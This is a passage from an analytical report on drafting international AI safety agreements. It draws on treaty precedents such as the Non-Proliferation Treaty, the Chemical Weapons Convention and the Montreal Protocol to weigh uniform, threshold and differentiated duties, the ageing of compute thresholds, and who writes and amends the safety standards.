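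| Legitimacy and distribution (Franck) | A part in negotiation for every party, clear wording, and regular review of who has gained | Grounds for reopening an unfair text |
| No gatekeeping (Pakistan and India) | Limits on denying technology for safety reasons; expiry dates for pauses | Freedom to build AI, with no promise of help |
| Protection for buyers (Barbados) | Liability for foreign developers and a right to disconnect their systems | Compensation and a means of stopping harm |

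Trump's position has no row because it would produce no global text. A drafter could still use it for an agreement between A and B. That agreement would create no duties for C and D, and would give them rights only if A and B chose to include some.

One agreement can combine several of the rows. The Non-Proliferation Treaty is a well-known precedent for pairing a prohibition with assistance, since it combines limits on nuclear weapons with cooperation on civilian nuclear energy. A drafter who adopts Rawls's version has to choose the target of assistance carefully. D trains no frontier models, so help with testing domestic models would be almost no use to it. D needs to be able to judge the models it imports, and the assistance article should specify this.

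The clause against gatekeeping is harder to combine with the rest, because A may have good reason to withhold a model's weights from a state that cannot protect them from theft. Drafters can reduce this conflict by requiring any party that refuses a transfer on safety grounds to name the published standard the buyer has failed, and to drop the objection once the buyer meets it. This would help D much less if A alone wrote the standard.

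## Choosing between one duty for all and different duties by class

After settling how much the agreement will share, drafters still have to decide which parties owe each safety duty. They can impose a duty on every party, only on parties that carry out an activity on a large enough scale, or only on a named class of states.

### Three ways to write a duty

A uniform duty applies to every party in the same way at all times. A threshold duty has the same wording for all parties but applies only to those whose activity passes a stated level. A differentiated duty is one that the text assigns to one class of parties but not to another, or assigns to the other class only from a later date.

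British driving law has all three kinds of rule. Everyone must stop at a red light. Anyone who drives a vehicle over 7.5 tonnes needs a lorry licence. People who passed their car test before 1997 may drive vehicles of up to 7.5 tonnes, while most of those who passed later are limited to 3.5 tonnes.

In *Existing Legal Treatment of Developing Countries* (1989), the law professor Daniel Magraw similarly sorts treaty norms into three kinds. An absolute norm treats all countries identically, regardless of their circumstances. His example is the duty to give immediate notice of a nuclear accident that may harm other countries. A differential norm explicitly sets different standards for different countries, as the ozone treaty does by giving developing countries later deadlines. A contextual norm uses the same words for everyone, but what it requires depends on the country. Under the World Heritage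 Convention, for instance, each state must protect its heritage "to the utmost of its own resources".

Absolute norms correspond to uniform duties and differential norms to differentiated ones. Threshold duties resemble contextual norms, since both require different amounts of work from different states under the same wording, but threshold duties leave much less to judgement. Suppose the four invented states promised to test frontier models to the utmost of their resources. D has no testers, so it would comply by doing nothing, and A could argue for years about whether its 200 testers were its utmost. Under a threshold duty, a state whose developer passes the stated level owes the full test, whether or not it can easily carry one out.

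Uniform duties are easy to explain and hard to call discriminatory. Magraw found that absolute norms predominated in international law. Uniform duties work best when every party can comply. The 1973 convention on trade in endangered species consists almost entirely of absolute obligations, and Magraw suggests this may be because rich and poor countries alike could control imports and exports. A uniform duty fails when some parties cannot perform it, or when negotiators weaken it until everyone can.

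A threshold duty puts the work on states with activity above the threshold and spares D paperwork about training runs it does not have. But it depends on someone choosing the right threshold, and it gives developers a reason to stay just below it.

Differentiated duties can reflect real differences between states and may persuade poorer ones to join, but the classes can remain after the reasons for them have gone. They can also hurt the states they are meant to help. Magraw points out that developing countries had to keep their use of ozone-depleting chemicals below 0.3 kilograms per person to qualify for the ozone treaty's easier terms. Many rich countries would still be far above that level after halving their consumption.

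### The same ban on chemical weapons for everyone

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, forbids every member to develop, produce, stockpile or use chemical weapons. Members that had stockpiles had to destroy them. On 7 July 2023 the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which implements the convention, confirmed that the last declared stockpile had been destroyed. OPCW (2023) put the total destroyed since 1997 at 72,304.34 tonnes.

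Eight members had held all the declared chemical weapons, according to NACWC, India's national authority for the convention. The OPCW had 193 members at the time, so the other 185 met the duty to destroy stockpiles by having none. The United States, one of the richest members, was the last to finish. Its deadline was extended from 2007 to 2012, according to Common Dreams' *Years Behind Schedule, US Destroys Last Chemical Weapons Stockpile*, and it finished eleven years after the extended deadline.

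This uniform duty reduced inequality between states, because the members with the most chemical weapons had the most to give up. By contrast, the four states' testing rule would leave A with its compute and its lead. Governments that held chemical weapons probably found the ban easier to accept because they had other weapons and did not expect to need chemical ones. No leading state in 2026 sees frontier AI as something it can do without.

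The tonnage destroyed is strong evidence that members destroyed the chemical weapons they declared, but it cannot show that every member declared everything. The OPCW itself mentioned recent uses of toxic chemicals as weapons, and four states had still not joined the Chemical Weapons Convention.

Two features of the Chemical Weapons Convention are useful for AI. First, it defines a chemical weapon mainly by purpose. Any toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless its holder intends it for a permitted use, such as industry or medicine, and has a quantity that fits that use. The ban therefore covers new poisons without an amendment. Second, the convention bans chemical weapons for all members but adds reporting duties that apply only above set quantities, so the paperwork falls on countries with a chemical industry. For example, a member must declare any plant site that makes more than 30 tonnes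 a year of phosgene, which armies used as a poison gas in the First World War and manufacturers now use to make plastics.

### Two classes of state under the nuclear treaty

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 divides its parties by a date. Article IX defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Five countries qualify: the United States, Russia (as successor to the Soviet Union), the United Kingdom, France and China. China held its first test in October 1964. India held its first in 1974, so it could join only by giving up nuclear weapons, and it has never joined.

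The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, published by UNODA, gives nuclear-weapon states and other states different duties. Nuclear-weapon states must not transfer the weapons or help others to get them. The other states must not acquire them and, unlike the nuclear-weapon states, must accept international inspections. In return, Article IV recognises every party's right to civilian nuclear energy and provides for the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information. Article VI commits all parties to negotiate in good faith on ending the nuclear arms race and on disarmament.

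The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty defines the duties of the weaker class, states without nuclear weapons, much more precisely than the promises made to them. Those that joined at the start had to begin negotiating their inspection agreements within 180 days of the treaty's entry into force, and the agreements had to take effect within 18 months of the start of negotiations. Article VI calls only for the arms race to end "at an early date", without giving a year or a number of warheads.

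The Non-Proliferation Treaty's ban on spreading nuclear weapons has held up fairly well. The treaty has 191 parties, and only four states besides the five it recognises as nuclear powers have the weapons: India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea, which announced its withdrawal from the treaty in 2003. Many more governments had the engineers and money to build a bomb, though alliances and cost discouraged them as well as the treaty.

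The promise in Article IV was partly kept. Many countries have received help with reactors, nuclear medicine and crop research. But after India's 1974 test the main exporters formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group, and they have long been reluctant to sell uranium enrichment equipment, which can produce reactor fuel or bomb material. In 2008 the group exempted India from its main restriction on civilian trade. India thus received much of what the treaty had offered to states that renounced nuclear weapons, without renouncing them. Article V also promised cheap access to peaceful nuclear explosions for jobs such as digging canals, but this promise was never fulfilled because governments lost interest in the technology. Drafters of an AI agreement could make the same mistake by promising a particular chip or model that is obsolete a few years later.

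The record on Article VI is worse. The world's nuclear stockpile did fall from about 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s to roughly 12,000 in recent years, mainly because Washington and Moscow cut theirs, but the end of the Cold War probably explains more of that fall than Article VI does. The five nuclear-weapon states have never negotiated together on abolishing their arsenals. In 1995 the parties extended the treaty indefinitely, so the other states lost the option of letting it lapse if the five did not disarm.

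The latest review conference, held in New York in April and May 2026, was the third in a row to end without an agreed final document. The last to agree on one was in 2010, according to Jiji Press' *NPT Review Conference Ends without Final Document* (2026). The immediate obstacle in 2026 was a sentence saying that Iran could never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons. Diplomats told Flatoff and Kimball (*2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, 2026) that the United States insisted on keeping it and Iran refused to accept it. The failure therefore can't be blamed on disarmament alone.

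But the conference also showed how little the other states can obtain under Article VI. Flatoff and Kimball report that the five nuclear-weapon states worked together to remove specific disarmament commitments from the draft. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) lists what had been removed by the fourth revision, including the principle that extending the treaty indefinitely does not entitle anyone to keep nuclear weapons indefinitely. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said afterwards that the five were wrong to assume that others would keep their own commitments without progress on disarmament. The next conference is in 2031.

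An AI agreement should therefore set the same kind of deadline for promises to the weaker class as for that class's duties. If D must report its computing sites within 180 days, A should have a deadline for training D's testers, and D should be able to suspend some of its own duties if A misses it.

### Ratios for battleships

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 went further than sorting states into classes and wrote their relative strength into law. After the First World War, Britain, the United States and Japan were building battleships that none of them could comfortably afford. They agreed with France and Italy to scrap many ships, to stop building new battleships for ten years, with a few exceptions, and to observe these limits on later replacements:

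| Party | Battleship tonnage allowed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| British Empire | 525,000 | 5 |
| United States | 525,000 | 5 |
| Japan | 315,000 | 3 |
| France | 175,000 | 1.67 |
| Italy | 175,000 | 1.67 |

The treaty listed by name the ships to be scrapped. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from If Anyone Builds It, is the work of campaigners for a ban on superhuman AI and cites this list as a precedent for limits on AI training. Named ships and fixed tonnages left little to argue about, and the treaty ended the race in battleships for some years.

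Japan had asked for 70% of the American figure. Its naval staff believed that 70% would be enough to defend home waters against a fleet that had to cross the Pacific, and that 60% would not. American codebreakers were reading Tokyo's telegrams and knew that Japan's delegates were allowed to settle for 60%. Japan accepted 60% along with a ban on new fortifications in much of the western Pacific, which covered the American bases in the Philippines and Guam.

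Japan gave the required two years' notice at the end of 1934 and left the treaty at the end of 1936. It left partly because many officers regarded the ratio as a public statement that Japan was a second-rank power. A further treaty in 1930 limited Japanese cruisers, and a nationalist shot the prime minister who had accepted it. Japan had also occupied Manchuria in 1931 and wanted a navy that could keep other powers from interfering in East Asia. When talks on a new treaty began, Japan demanded equal limits. Britain and the United States refused, and the Japanese delegation walked out of the London conference in January 1936.

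Resentment of the 5:3 ratio does not prove that it was a bad bargain for Japan. American industry was several times the size of Japan's, so without a treaty the gap in ships could grow far beyond 5:3, as it did during the Second World War. Some Japanese admirals made this argument in 1922. A fixed ratio can protect the weaker party from a race it would lose, but that party's politicians have to defend the smaller number at home.

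A compute ratio for A and B would have the same problem. If the treaty fixed their shares at 70 to 20, B's government would have to explain why its people deserved the smaller share. If B then expanded its chip industry faster than A, the ratio would hold it back, and B's reason to leave would grow stronger each year.

The parties to the naval treaty also soon exploited its size threshold. Warships of no more than 10,000 tons, with guns of no more than eight inches, did not count towards the battleship limits, so all five navies built cruisers as close to 10,000 tons as they could. The competition moved to ships the ratios did not cover.

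### The three forms applied to frontier AI

A uniform AI duty could ban a specific practice, such as "No party may allow anyone in its territory to operate an AI system that copies itself onto other people's computers without permission." All four invented states can accept this, and it protects D as much as A. It applies regardless of how much compute anyone used, so it also covers an old model running in D's only university. However, D may be unable to tell whether the practice is going on, and a careless definition of "copies itself" might cover an ordinary software update.

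A threshold duty could require any party to test a model before release if its training used more than a stated amount of compute. Compute is a proxy for danger. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, explains that governments accept a proxy because they can know the compute in advance but often learn what a model can do only after its developer has trained or even released it. Companies that can afford a very large training run can presumably also afford the tests, so the burden doesn't fall on small firms.

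A differentiated duty could be a licence for existing developers only. Companies that had trained a frontier model by 1 January 2027 could continue to do so, and nobody else could start. This might well be the safest of the three for a few years, because inspectors would have perhaps ten companies to watch. But it would assign rights by a cutoff date, as the nuclear treaty does. A developer in C that missed the date by a month would be permanently excluded, however careful it was.

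Magraw discusses an argument about pollution that bears on such a licence. John Locke held that people may take from a common resource if they leave enough, and as good, for others. A country that was almost alone in polluting a sea could therefore release a great deal without wronging anyone. But when more countries need the sea, each is entitled to release only an amount that takes the others into account, and the first country cannot keep its old amount merely because it started first. If the world can safely tolerate only a few frontier developers, A's companies are in the first country's position. They might still deserve licences because they are more competent or more closely supervised, but the treaty should then test competence and supervision, and let C's developer apply.

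### What the main proposals would require

In *International Agreements on AI Safety*, Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) review proposals published since 2023 and then make their own, a conditional AI safety treaty. Developers of models above a compute threshold would have to accept tests of those models and audits of their own security and management. Safety institutes would set and revise the threshold, which the paper does not specify. If the institutes were not convinced that a model's risk was acceptable, the government concerned would have to make sure that the model's development paused. The treaty would exempt nobody, unlike some rival plans, which exempt an international laboratory. Ideally, it would also cover military models.

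MIRI's *Summary* describes a much stricter draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit that expects superhuman AI built with present methods to end in catastrophe. The draft would impose a uniform ban on developing artificial superintelligence. Training above 10^22 FLOP would need monitoring and approval, and training above 10^24 would be illegal. Further training of a finished model would be illegal above 10^23. Groups of chips with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to move to monitored sites.

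Belfield proposes a Secure Chips Agreement, under which states could import large quantities of the most advanced AI chips only if an international agency had found that they met its safeguards. The idea comes from Article III of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which lets parties supply nuclear material to states without nuclear weapons only under safeguards. Belfield also calls his proposal an "NPT for AI", which is a little misleading because it does not copy the treaty's 1967 cutoff for nuclear-weapon states. A state that failed the assessment could comply later and be reassessed, so at least on paper, states could move into the class allowed to import these chips.

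| Proposal | Main form of duty | Who would have to change first |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional AI safety treaty | Threshold: audits, and a pause if the risk is unacceptable | Developers above the line, chiefly in A and B |
| MIRI draft | Uniform ban, with strict thresholds for training and chips | A, B and C, and any larger computing centre in D |
| Secure Chips Agreement | Differentiated: chip imports depend on certification | Importers without certified rules |

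The proposals also differ on who must take part. Scholefield and colleagues say their treaty needs both the United States and China to be effective. MIRI would begin with those two alone and add others later. Belfield thinks an agency of American allies, without China, is more likely. He concedes that critics may say his agreement unfairly divides states that are allowed a dangerous capability from those that are not, and he expects that importers such as the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia could resent it. Losing access to imports is also a much more serious penalty for a state that buys its chips than for one that makes them, so the agreement would most burden states that were already dependent.

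MIRI's draft is severe, but it largely avoids creating a permanent elite. It limits training to 10^24 FLOP, and MIRI cites an estimate that developers had already trained about 30 models with more than 10^25 FLOP by 2025. Like the chemical weapons ban, the limit would therefore take most from those who have most. But the annotated draft treats any training of a model that existed before the treaty as further training, which is legal up to 10^23 FLOP. A state with a giant model from 2026 could therefore go on adjusting it, although no latecomer could ever build one. The training limits have the same wording for every party, but the effect would resemble that of the Non-Proliferation Treaty's 1967 cutoff date. To prevent this, a drafter would have to restrict the old models as well.

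The annotated draft also denies non-parties the AI chips that could lead to superintelligence if unsupervised. Refusing to join could then leave D worse off, so its signature would be weak evidence of consent.

### Where to put the line

Proposed compute thresholds for international agreements range from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP, according to a review by Scholefield and colleagues. Domestic laws have tended to set higher thresholds. The European Union presumes that models above 10^25 FLOP pose systemic risk, and a 2023 American executive order, since revoked, required reports above 10^26. The highest of these figures is 100,000 times the lowest.

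Belfield estimates that OpenAI used 2×10^21 FLOP to train GPT-2, released in 2019, and 2×10^25 FLOP to train GPT-4, released in 2023. The lowest proposed threshold would have covered GPT-2, which could write a passable paragraph and posed little danger, while the 2023 order's threshold would have missed GPT-4. The choice of threshold therefore determines whether the duty falls on a few companies or on university departments.

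An agreement could require the four invented states to test any model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP before release. In the earlier example of a pause, their largest training runs were 100, 40, 5 and zero units. Here, one unit is 5×10^24 FLOP.

| State | Largest run, in FLOP | Must it test? |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5×10^26 | Yes |
| B | 2×10^26 | Yes |
| C | 2.5×10^25 | No |
| D | None | No |

The same text binds all four states, but only A and B have to do any testing. C could make its largest run almost four times as big and still not have to test. This seems sensible on the day the treaty starts.

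### How the line ages

Developers keep finding better methods, so they need less compute each year to reach a given level of ability. Nobody knows the rate precisely. If efficiency triples every year, a training run two years from now will do what takes nine times as much compute today. If efficiency improves sixfold each year, the figure is 36 times.

If efficiency improves by a factor of g each year, a run of F FLOP after t years is equivalent to a run of F × g^t FLOP using the methods available at the start. After two years, a run just under 10^26 FLOP would be equivalent to almost 9×10^26 FLOP at the slower rate and almost 3.6×10^27 at the faster one. Both are larger than A's largest run when the treaty began. If that run had produced a dangerous model, C could now produce one at least as capable without testing it or breaking any rule.

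C could match A's starting point without approaching the line. Its original run used a twentieth of the compute of A's. Repeating that run with newer methods, without adding chips, would reach A's starting point after about two years and nine months at the slower rate, or one year and eight months at the faster one.

However, C's engineers have to learn the new methods, which companies in A may keep secret, and some improvements help very large training runs more than modest ones. A will probably improve too, so C will not catch up merely by adopting these methods. Even so, the fact that A has a better model does not make a hospital in D any safer from C's model.

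As the line ages, people also disagree about what it is for. Drafters who want to catch a fixed level of danger must lower it as methods improve, after two years to about 1.1×10^25 or 2.8×10^24 FLOP, depending on the rate of improvement. But Belfield says that the 10^26 threshold should rise over time, so that it covers only a few systems at the frontier. A treaty cannot do both with one number. Lowering the line is better for preventing harm, but at either rate it would bring C's existing run under the duty. C has ten testers and agreed to a rule that seemed to concern A and B. The treaty should state from the start that the line will fall far enough to cover C's run, and preferably give the formula.

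### Reviews and capability tests

The simplest response is a review clause. Its value depends on how often the review takes place, since the line drifts further in the meantime:

| Time between reviews | Drift if efficiency triples yearly | Drift if it improves sixfold yearly |
|---|---|---|
| Two months | 1.2 times | 1.3 times |
| One year | 3 times | 6 times |
| Three years | 27 times | 216 times |
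| Five years | 243 times | 7,776 times |

The nuclear treaty's five-year conferences would be too infrequent to keep the thresholds current. Scholefield and colleagues cite one proposal for yearly meetings in Geneva and another for revisions every couple of months. MIRI's draft has a review conference every three years, but it would let a technical body adjust the thresholds in between, and the head of that body could make an emergency change lasting up to thirty days. Parties could also write the expected drift into the treaty, so that the threshold falls by two thirds each year unless they decide otherwise. It would then keep falling even if a meeting deadlocked.

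Even with frequent reviews, compute is only a rough guide to ability. Developers can add abilities after the main training run, and Scholefield and colleagues report disagreement about whether to count the compute used to do so. The alternative is a capability test, in which evaluators give the finished model dangerous tasks, such as finding a way into a protected network, and apply the full duty if the model succeeds. Like the chemical weapons convention's definition by purpose, such a test is based on the danger itself, so better training methods do not weaken it the way they weaken a compute threshold.

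Capability tests have their own faults. They come after training, when a thief could already steal the model. Small changes to the instructions can alter the results considerably, and Britain's safety institute has said that tests cannot yet certify a system as safe. The researcher Luca Righetti, whom Scholefield and colleagues discuss, adds that a model that fails a test of dangerous biology questions is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes can't necessarily help a beginner make a weapon.

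Righetti's point suggests a way to combine compute thresholds with capability tests. Compute would decide which runs a developer must report before training. Models below the main compute threshold but above a much lower one would then take a short capability test, and those that did well would get a full examination instead of an automatic ban. MIRI's draft instead uses tests to help its technical body decide where to set the compute thresholds.

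MIRI would also restrict research that greatly reduces the compute needed for powerful general-purpose systems, so that the compute threshold goes out of date more slowly. This could work better than repeatedly lowering the threshold, if anyone could enforce it. But efficient methods are the main way for a state with few chips, such as C, to get more out of them, so a ban on finding such methods would hurt C far more than A.

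A clause for the four states might read: "Each party shall have a model fully examined before release if its training used more compute than the current threshold, or if it passes any test on the agreed list." C would then have to examine a dangerous model even if the compute threshold was out of date. But its ten testers would have to run the short tests on models that the original rule did not cover, and D would need someone to do the same as soon as a developer there trained a model large enough to qualify.

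## Deciding who writes and amends the safety standard

The clause for the four states depends on a "current threshold" and an "agreed list" of tests. Both will change many times. Whoever changes them decides what the parties have promised, so one state can set the content of a duty that all four share equally.

If A's testers draw up the list, they would probably choose the dangers A's government worries about and the methods A's companies already use, and they would test in A's language. A model could then pass every test and still give dangerous medical advice in D's main language. This could happen without bad faith, because A's testers know their own country's problems best.

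Governments identify different risks when they write their own AI policies. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026) compares the African Union's 2024 AI strategy with the European Union's AI Act. The Act sorts AI systems by the severity of their risk, while the African strategy sorts risks by kind, including environmental damage, unemployment and the erosion of local knowledge. The strategy also covers electronic waste and data centres' water use, which a test for hacking ability would not detect. A drafter may have good reasons to leave water use out of a frontier safety standard, but African governments could fairly object if others made that choice without them.

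### Why the standard usually goes in an annex

An annex is an attachment to a treaty, often a technical one, that the parties can usually change more easily than the articles. For example, the Chicago Convention of 1944, which governs civil aviation, puts its safety standards in annexes. A council adopts these standards by a two-thirds vote, and they take effect unless a majority of member states register disapproval. Changing the articles requires a two-thirds vote of the assembly of member states, then ratification by at least two thirds of all members.

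Shipping regulators switched to an easier amendment procedure after the earlier one failed. Governments adopted amendments to the 1960 convention on safety at sea six times between 1966 and 1973, but none received the required acceptance from two thirds of the parties, according to *Conventions*, a page from the International Maritime Organization, the UN agency for shipping. The 1974 convention that replaced it treats silence as consent for most technical changes, and amendments now generally take effect within 18 to 24 months.

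Eighteen months is still slow for AI. If training efficiency improves threefold a year, the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of about five in that time. If it improves sixfold, the factor is about 15. Changes to the ozone treaty's reduction schedules take effect faster, six months after formal notice. Over six months, the compute needed would fall by a factor of 1.7 or 2.4.

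If the annex is easy to amend, its contents should be limited. The thresholds and the test list belong there. The articles should settle who votes, whom the duties cover and what kinds of duty the annex may create. Otherwise, a majority could use a technical update to impose terms that no state ratified.

### Reserved seats for the most advanced states

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) promotes civilian nuclear technology and inspects nuclear material. Its statute bases the agency on the sovereign equality of all members but reserves seats on the Board of Governors for those with the most advanced nuclear technology. Every year the outgoing board designates the ten members "most advanced in the technology of atomic energy". The statute also lists eight regions, and if a region has none of the ten, the board adds that region's most advanced member. The General Conference, where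 every member has one vote, elects 22 more board members.

The board currently has 35 seats, 13 of them held by designated members. Each governor has one vote and a simple majority decides most questions, so the designated members cannot pass anything by themselves. But the budget needs a two-thirds majority, so their 13 votes are enough to block it. The designated members include the United States, Russia and China, so the 13 would rarely vote as one group.

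*A Long and Tiresome Journey* (Mayhew, 2026) describes how governments arrived at this formula and then failed to change it. During the drafting in 1956, India warned that domination by a few industrial countries would produce "a colonial situation", and Egypt argued that countries claiming nuclear superiority should have to prove it. By 1969 the United States was itself describing the reserved places as "11 de facto permanent members". The board never settled how to measure nuclear superiority. An expert group set up in 1995 found fair support for a list of criteria but could not agree on how much weight to give each.

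States that wanted the elected seats did not always win them. In 1957, African countries expected a second seat for Africa and the Middle East because of an unwritten understanding, but the conference did not elect their candidate, Morocco. After African candidates lost again in 1961, the board invited Ghana and Tunisia to attend without a vote, which some governors called second-class membership.

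The statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency sets the composition of its board, so changing it requires a two-thirds vote of the conference and then acceptance by two thirds of the members. A 1999 amendment would enlarge the board to 43 members, but it had not entered into force by 2026. The amendment also cannot take effect until the board and the conference each approve, by 90%, a list assigning every member state to a region. A state outside all eight regions cannot serve on the board, and in 1997 the board's chair said that this exclusion conflicted with sovereign equality.

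The board of the International Atomic Energy Agency can write a stricter standard more easily than it can impose one. In May 1997 it approved a model agreement for more intrusive inspections, after inspectors had missed a secret weapons programme in Iraq. Each state then had to decide for itself whether to conclude such an agreement, and some still have not concluded one.

The whole membership of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) elects the states that fill the reserved places on its council. Under Article 50 of the Chicago Convention, the assembly must give adequate representation to "the States of chief importance in air transport", to states that provide the most navigation facilities, and to the world's main regions. The first group holds 11 of the council's 36 seats. Russia lost its seat in that group in 2022, when it won 80 votes and needed 86. It kept its seat at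 the IAEA, where the outgoing board fills the reserved places.

An election therefore lets weaker states remove a leading state from the body that writes the standard. They may welcome that power, but using it against A would exclude the state with most of the compute. To apply either organisation's method to AI, states would also have to define "most advanced". Different states could get a seat depending on whether compute is counted by location or by use.

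### A majority of richer and of poorer parties

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Article 2(9) lets the parties adjust the schedule for chemicals that the treaty already covers. They must first try to reach consensus. If they fail, they may vote, and an adjustment then needs three things:

1. two thirds of all parties voting;
2. a majority of the voting developing countries that operate under Article 5 of the treaty;
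3. a majority of the other parties voting.

An adjustment binds every party, including those that voted against it. Adding a new chemical is harder because it requires an amendment that states must ratify.

The original 1987 text instead required the two-thirds majority to represent at least half of the parties' total consumption of the controlled chemicals, which gave the largest users great weight. In London in 1990, the parties replaced this requirement with the double majority and created a fund for developing countries. The double majority gave poorer states a collective veto even though they used far less of the chemicals.

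In 2007 the parties to the Montreal Protocol brought forward the phase-out of hydrochlorofluorocarbons, a group of refrigerant chemicals, by ten years, to 2020 for developed countries and 2030 for developing ones, with small allowances for servicing old equipment. The parties agreed by consensus, as they generally have on adjustments. If they had voted, the change would have needed majorities of both developed and developing countries. This rule may have encouraged compromise, because neither group could count on outvoting the other. But there is little evidence of how a major power would behave after losing such a vote.

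### A club whose rules others adopt

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision writes international rules for banks, such as how much capital they must hold against losses. The central bank governors of a group of rich countries created it in 1974, after the collapse of a German bank disrupted foreign exchange markets. Its members came from 13 countries until 2009, when it admitted large emerging economies, including China, India and Brazil. It now has 45 member institutions from 28 jurisdictions, of which South Africa is the only one in Africa.

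Under its charter, the Basel Committee's decisions have no legal force. Members decide by consensus and agree to put the standards into their own law, but they do not always do so on time. The final part of the Basel III rules was due in January 2023, and the United States had not published its proposed version by then.

Many countries adopt the Basel Committee's banking rules without having a seat on the committee. In 2010 the Financial Stability Institute, which trains bank supervisors, counted 112 countries that had adopted Basel II or planned to. Only 27 jurisdictions had a seat at the time.

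Poor countries' adoption of Basel banking standards is weak evidence that the rules suit them. Basel II lets large banks calculate some risks with their own models, which a supervisor has to check. Its simpler method relies partly on credit ratings, which few companies in poor countries have. Emily Jones and colleagues examined eleven cases in *The Political Economy of Bank Regulation in Developing Countries* (2020) and found that governments often adopted Basel standards to reassure foreign investors or to help their banks expand abroad, and that some adopted rules on paper without enforcing them. Ethiopia, which kept foreign banks out, had much less reason to adopt the standards and stayed with simpler rules. The eleven cases can show how this pressure works but not how common it is.

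An AI club could produce the same result. D might copy A's testing rules to attract data centres, even though its officials could not tell whether a company had run the tests properly. The standard would then appear to cover D but would do little to make D's hospitals safer.

### Silence as consent

Under tacit acceptance, an amendment takes effect on a set date unless enough parties object first. i-law's *The Ratification of Maritime Conventions* reproduces the procedure in the 1974 safety convention. For most technical changes it works like this:

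1. Two thirds of the governments voting in the Maritime Safety Committee adopt the amendment, with at least a third of all parties present.
2. Governments have two years to object, or a shorter period of at least one year if the committee chooses it by two thirds.
3. The amendment fails if more than a third of the parties object, or if the objectors' merchant fleets make up at least half of the world's tonnage.
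4. If it survives, it takes effect six months later for everyone except those that objected.

A government that objects to an amendment is not bound by it, but other governments no longer have to recognise its ships' certificates on the matter the amendment covers. A government that only needs more time can exempt itself for up to a year, and the others must keep accepting its certificates during that time.

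The tonnage test credits each ship to the state where it is registered. Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands register well over a third of the world's tonnage, mostly for owners elsewhere, so three small states have weight far out of proportion to the size of their economies. An AI treaty that weighted objections by the location of compute would similarly give more weight to any small state that hosts large data centres.

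The shipping agency's attempt to price greenhouse gas emissions shows the limits of this procedure. In April 2025, states voted 63 to 16 to approve a plan to charge ships for emissions above set limits, according to gCaptain's *IMO Delays Adoption of Global Shipping Carbon Tax by One Year*. Formal adoption was due that October. AFP's *US threatens to sanction nations that back shipping carbon tax* (2025) reports that, a week before the adoption vote, the American government threatened countries that supported the plan with visa restrictions, port bans and sanctions on officials.

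The states then voted 57 to 49, with 21 abstentions, to adjourn for a year. According to CIMAC's *Extraordinary IMO MEPC Meeting Fails to Adopt Net Zero Framework*, China and India voted to postpone, and Japan and South Korea abstained, although all four had supported the plan in April. The threats probably changed some votes, but we cannot tell how many from the totals, because governments had other reasons to hesitate and 24 more delegations took part than in April.

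BIMCO, an international shipping association, reports in *The what, why and what's next of the 2nd MEPC Extraordinary Meeting* (2025) on a proposal at the October meeting to change the procedure and require explicit acceptance for this amendment. That would have left its starting date uncertain, perhaps for many years. Some states had also argued that a charging scheme went beyond the scope of the pollution convention, though the agency's lawyers advised that the parties could include it. Saudi Arabia moved to adjourn before anyone voted on the procedure.

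In December 2026 the agency again postponed adoption, to October 2027, according to Arab News' *UN maritime agency delays adopting plan to decarbonize ships*. Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026) reports that most parties, by then including China, backed the original plan. But the meeting approved a weaker text as the likely basis for further talks and set no new emissions targets.

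Tacit acceptance speeds up only the steps after adoption, so it doesn't help a proposal that cannot get adopted. Postponing was also easier than deciding, because a simple majority could adjourn while adoption needed two thirds. An AI treaty should require the same majority to postpone a safety update as to adopt it, or limit any postponement to a few months.

### Who writes AI standards now

MIRI would give the final say to the leading states. Its proposed Executive Council, initially and perhaps permanently the United States and China, would act unanimously. Any council member could veto the technical body's changes to the thresholds, and fundamental changes would need the council's consensus. Neither leading state could be outvoted, which would give both a reason to join. Any other state that joined would take on duties that those two governments could change without its vote.

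The network of safety institutes resembles the early Basel Committee in that other governments could adopt its methods without having helped to write them. Kenya was the only African founder. The comparison is limited because China was not a founder, and a group without one of the two leading AI states is less likely to set a world standard than one that includes every major banking centre.

Each state has one vote in the UN General Assembly, but the Assembly's resolutions on AI are not binding. A conference open to all UN members could adopt a treaty by majority vote, but it would bind only the states that joined. In 2017, 122 states voted for the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, with one against and one abstaining. No state with nuclear weapons took part in the negotiations, and none has joined. Many states could help write an AI treaty this way, but it might cover very little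 frontier compute.

Formal standards bodies offer another route. In 2023, the joint AI committee of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and its electrical counterpart, the IEC, produced ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for how organisations manage AI. National standards institutes each have one vote on drafts. A draft passes if at least two thirds of the participating members that vote are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. In recent years, roughly 40 of ISO's 170 or so national bodies have been participating members of the committee, and others only observe.

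Members there have equal votes but not an equal part in writing the standards. Experts draft them in working groups, which large companies can afford to pay engineers to attend for years. The standards are voluntary, but World Trade Organization rules call for governments to use relevant international standards as a basis for their technical regulations. A standard that D had no part in drafting could therefore affect what D may require of imported AI systems.

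*Governing AI for Humanity*, the 2024 report of the UN Secretary-General's advisory body on AI, contains the best-known count of countries excluded from AI initiatives. It examined seven initiatives outside the UN and found that seven countries took part in all of them and 118 took part in none. The first number means little because one of the initiatives was a statement by the G7, a group of seven rich democracies, so no other country could have taken part in all seven. The figure of 118 is more informative because it represents about three fifths of UN members.

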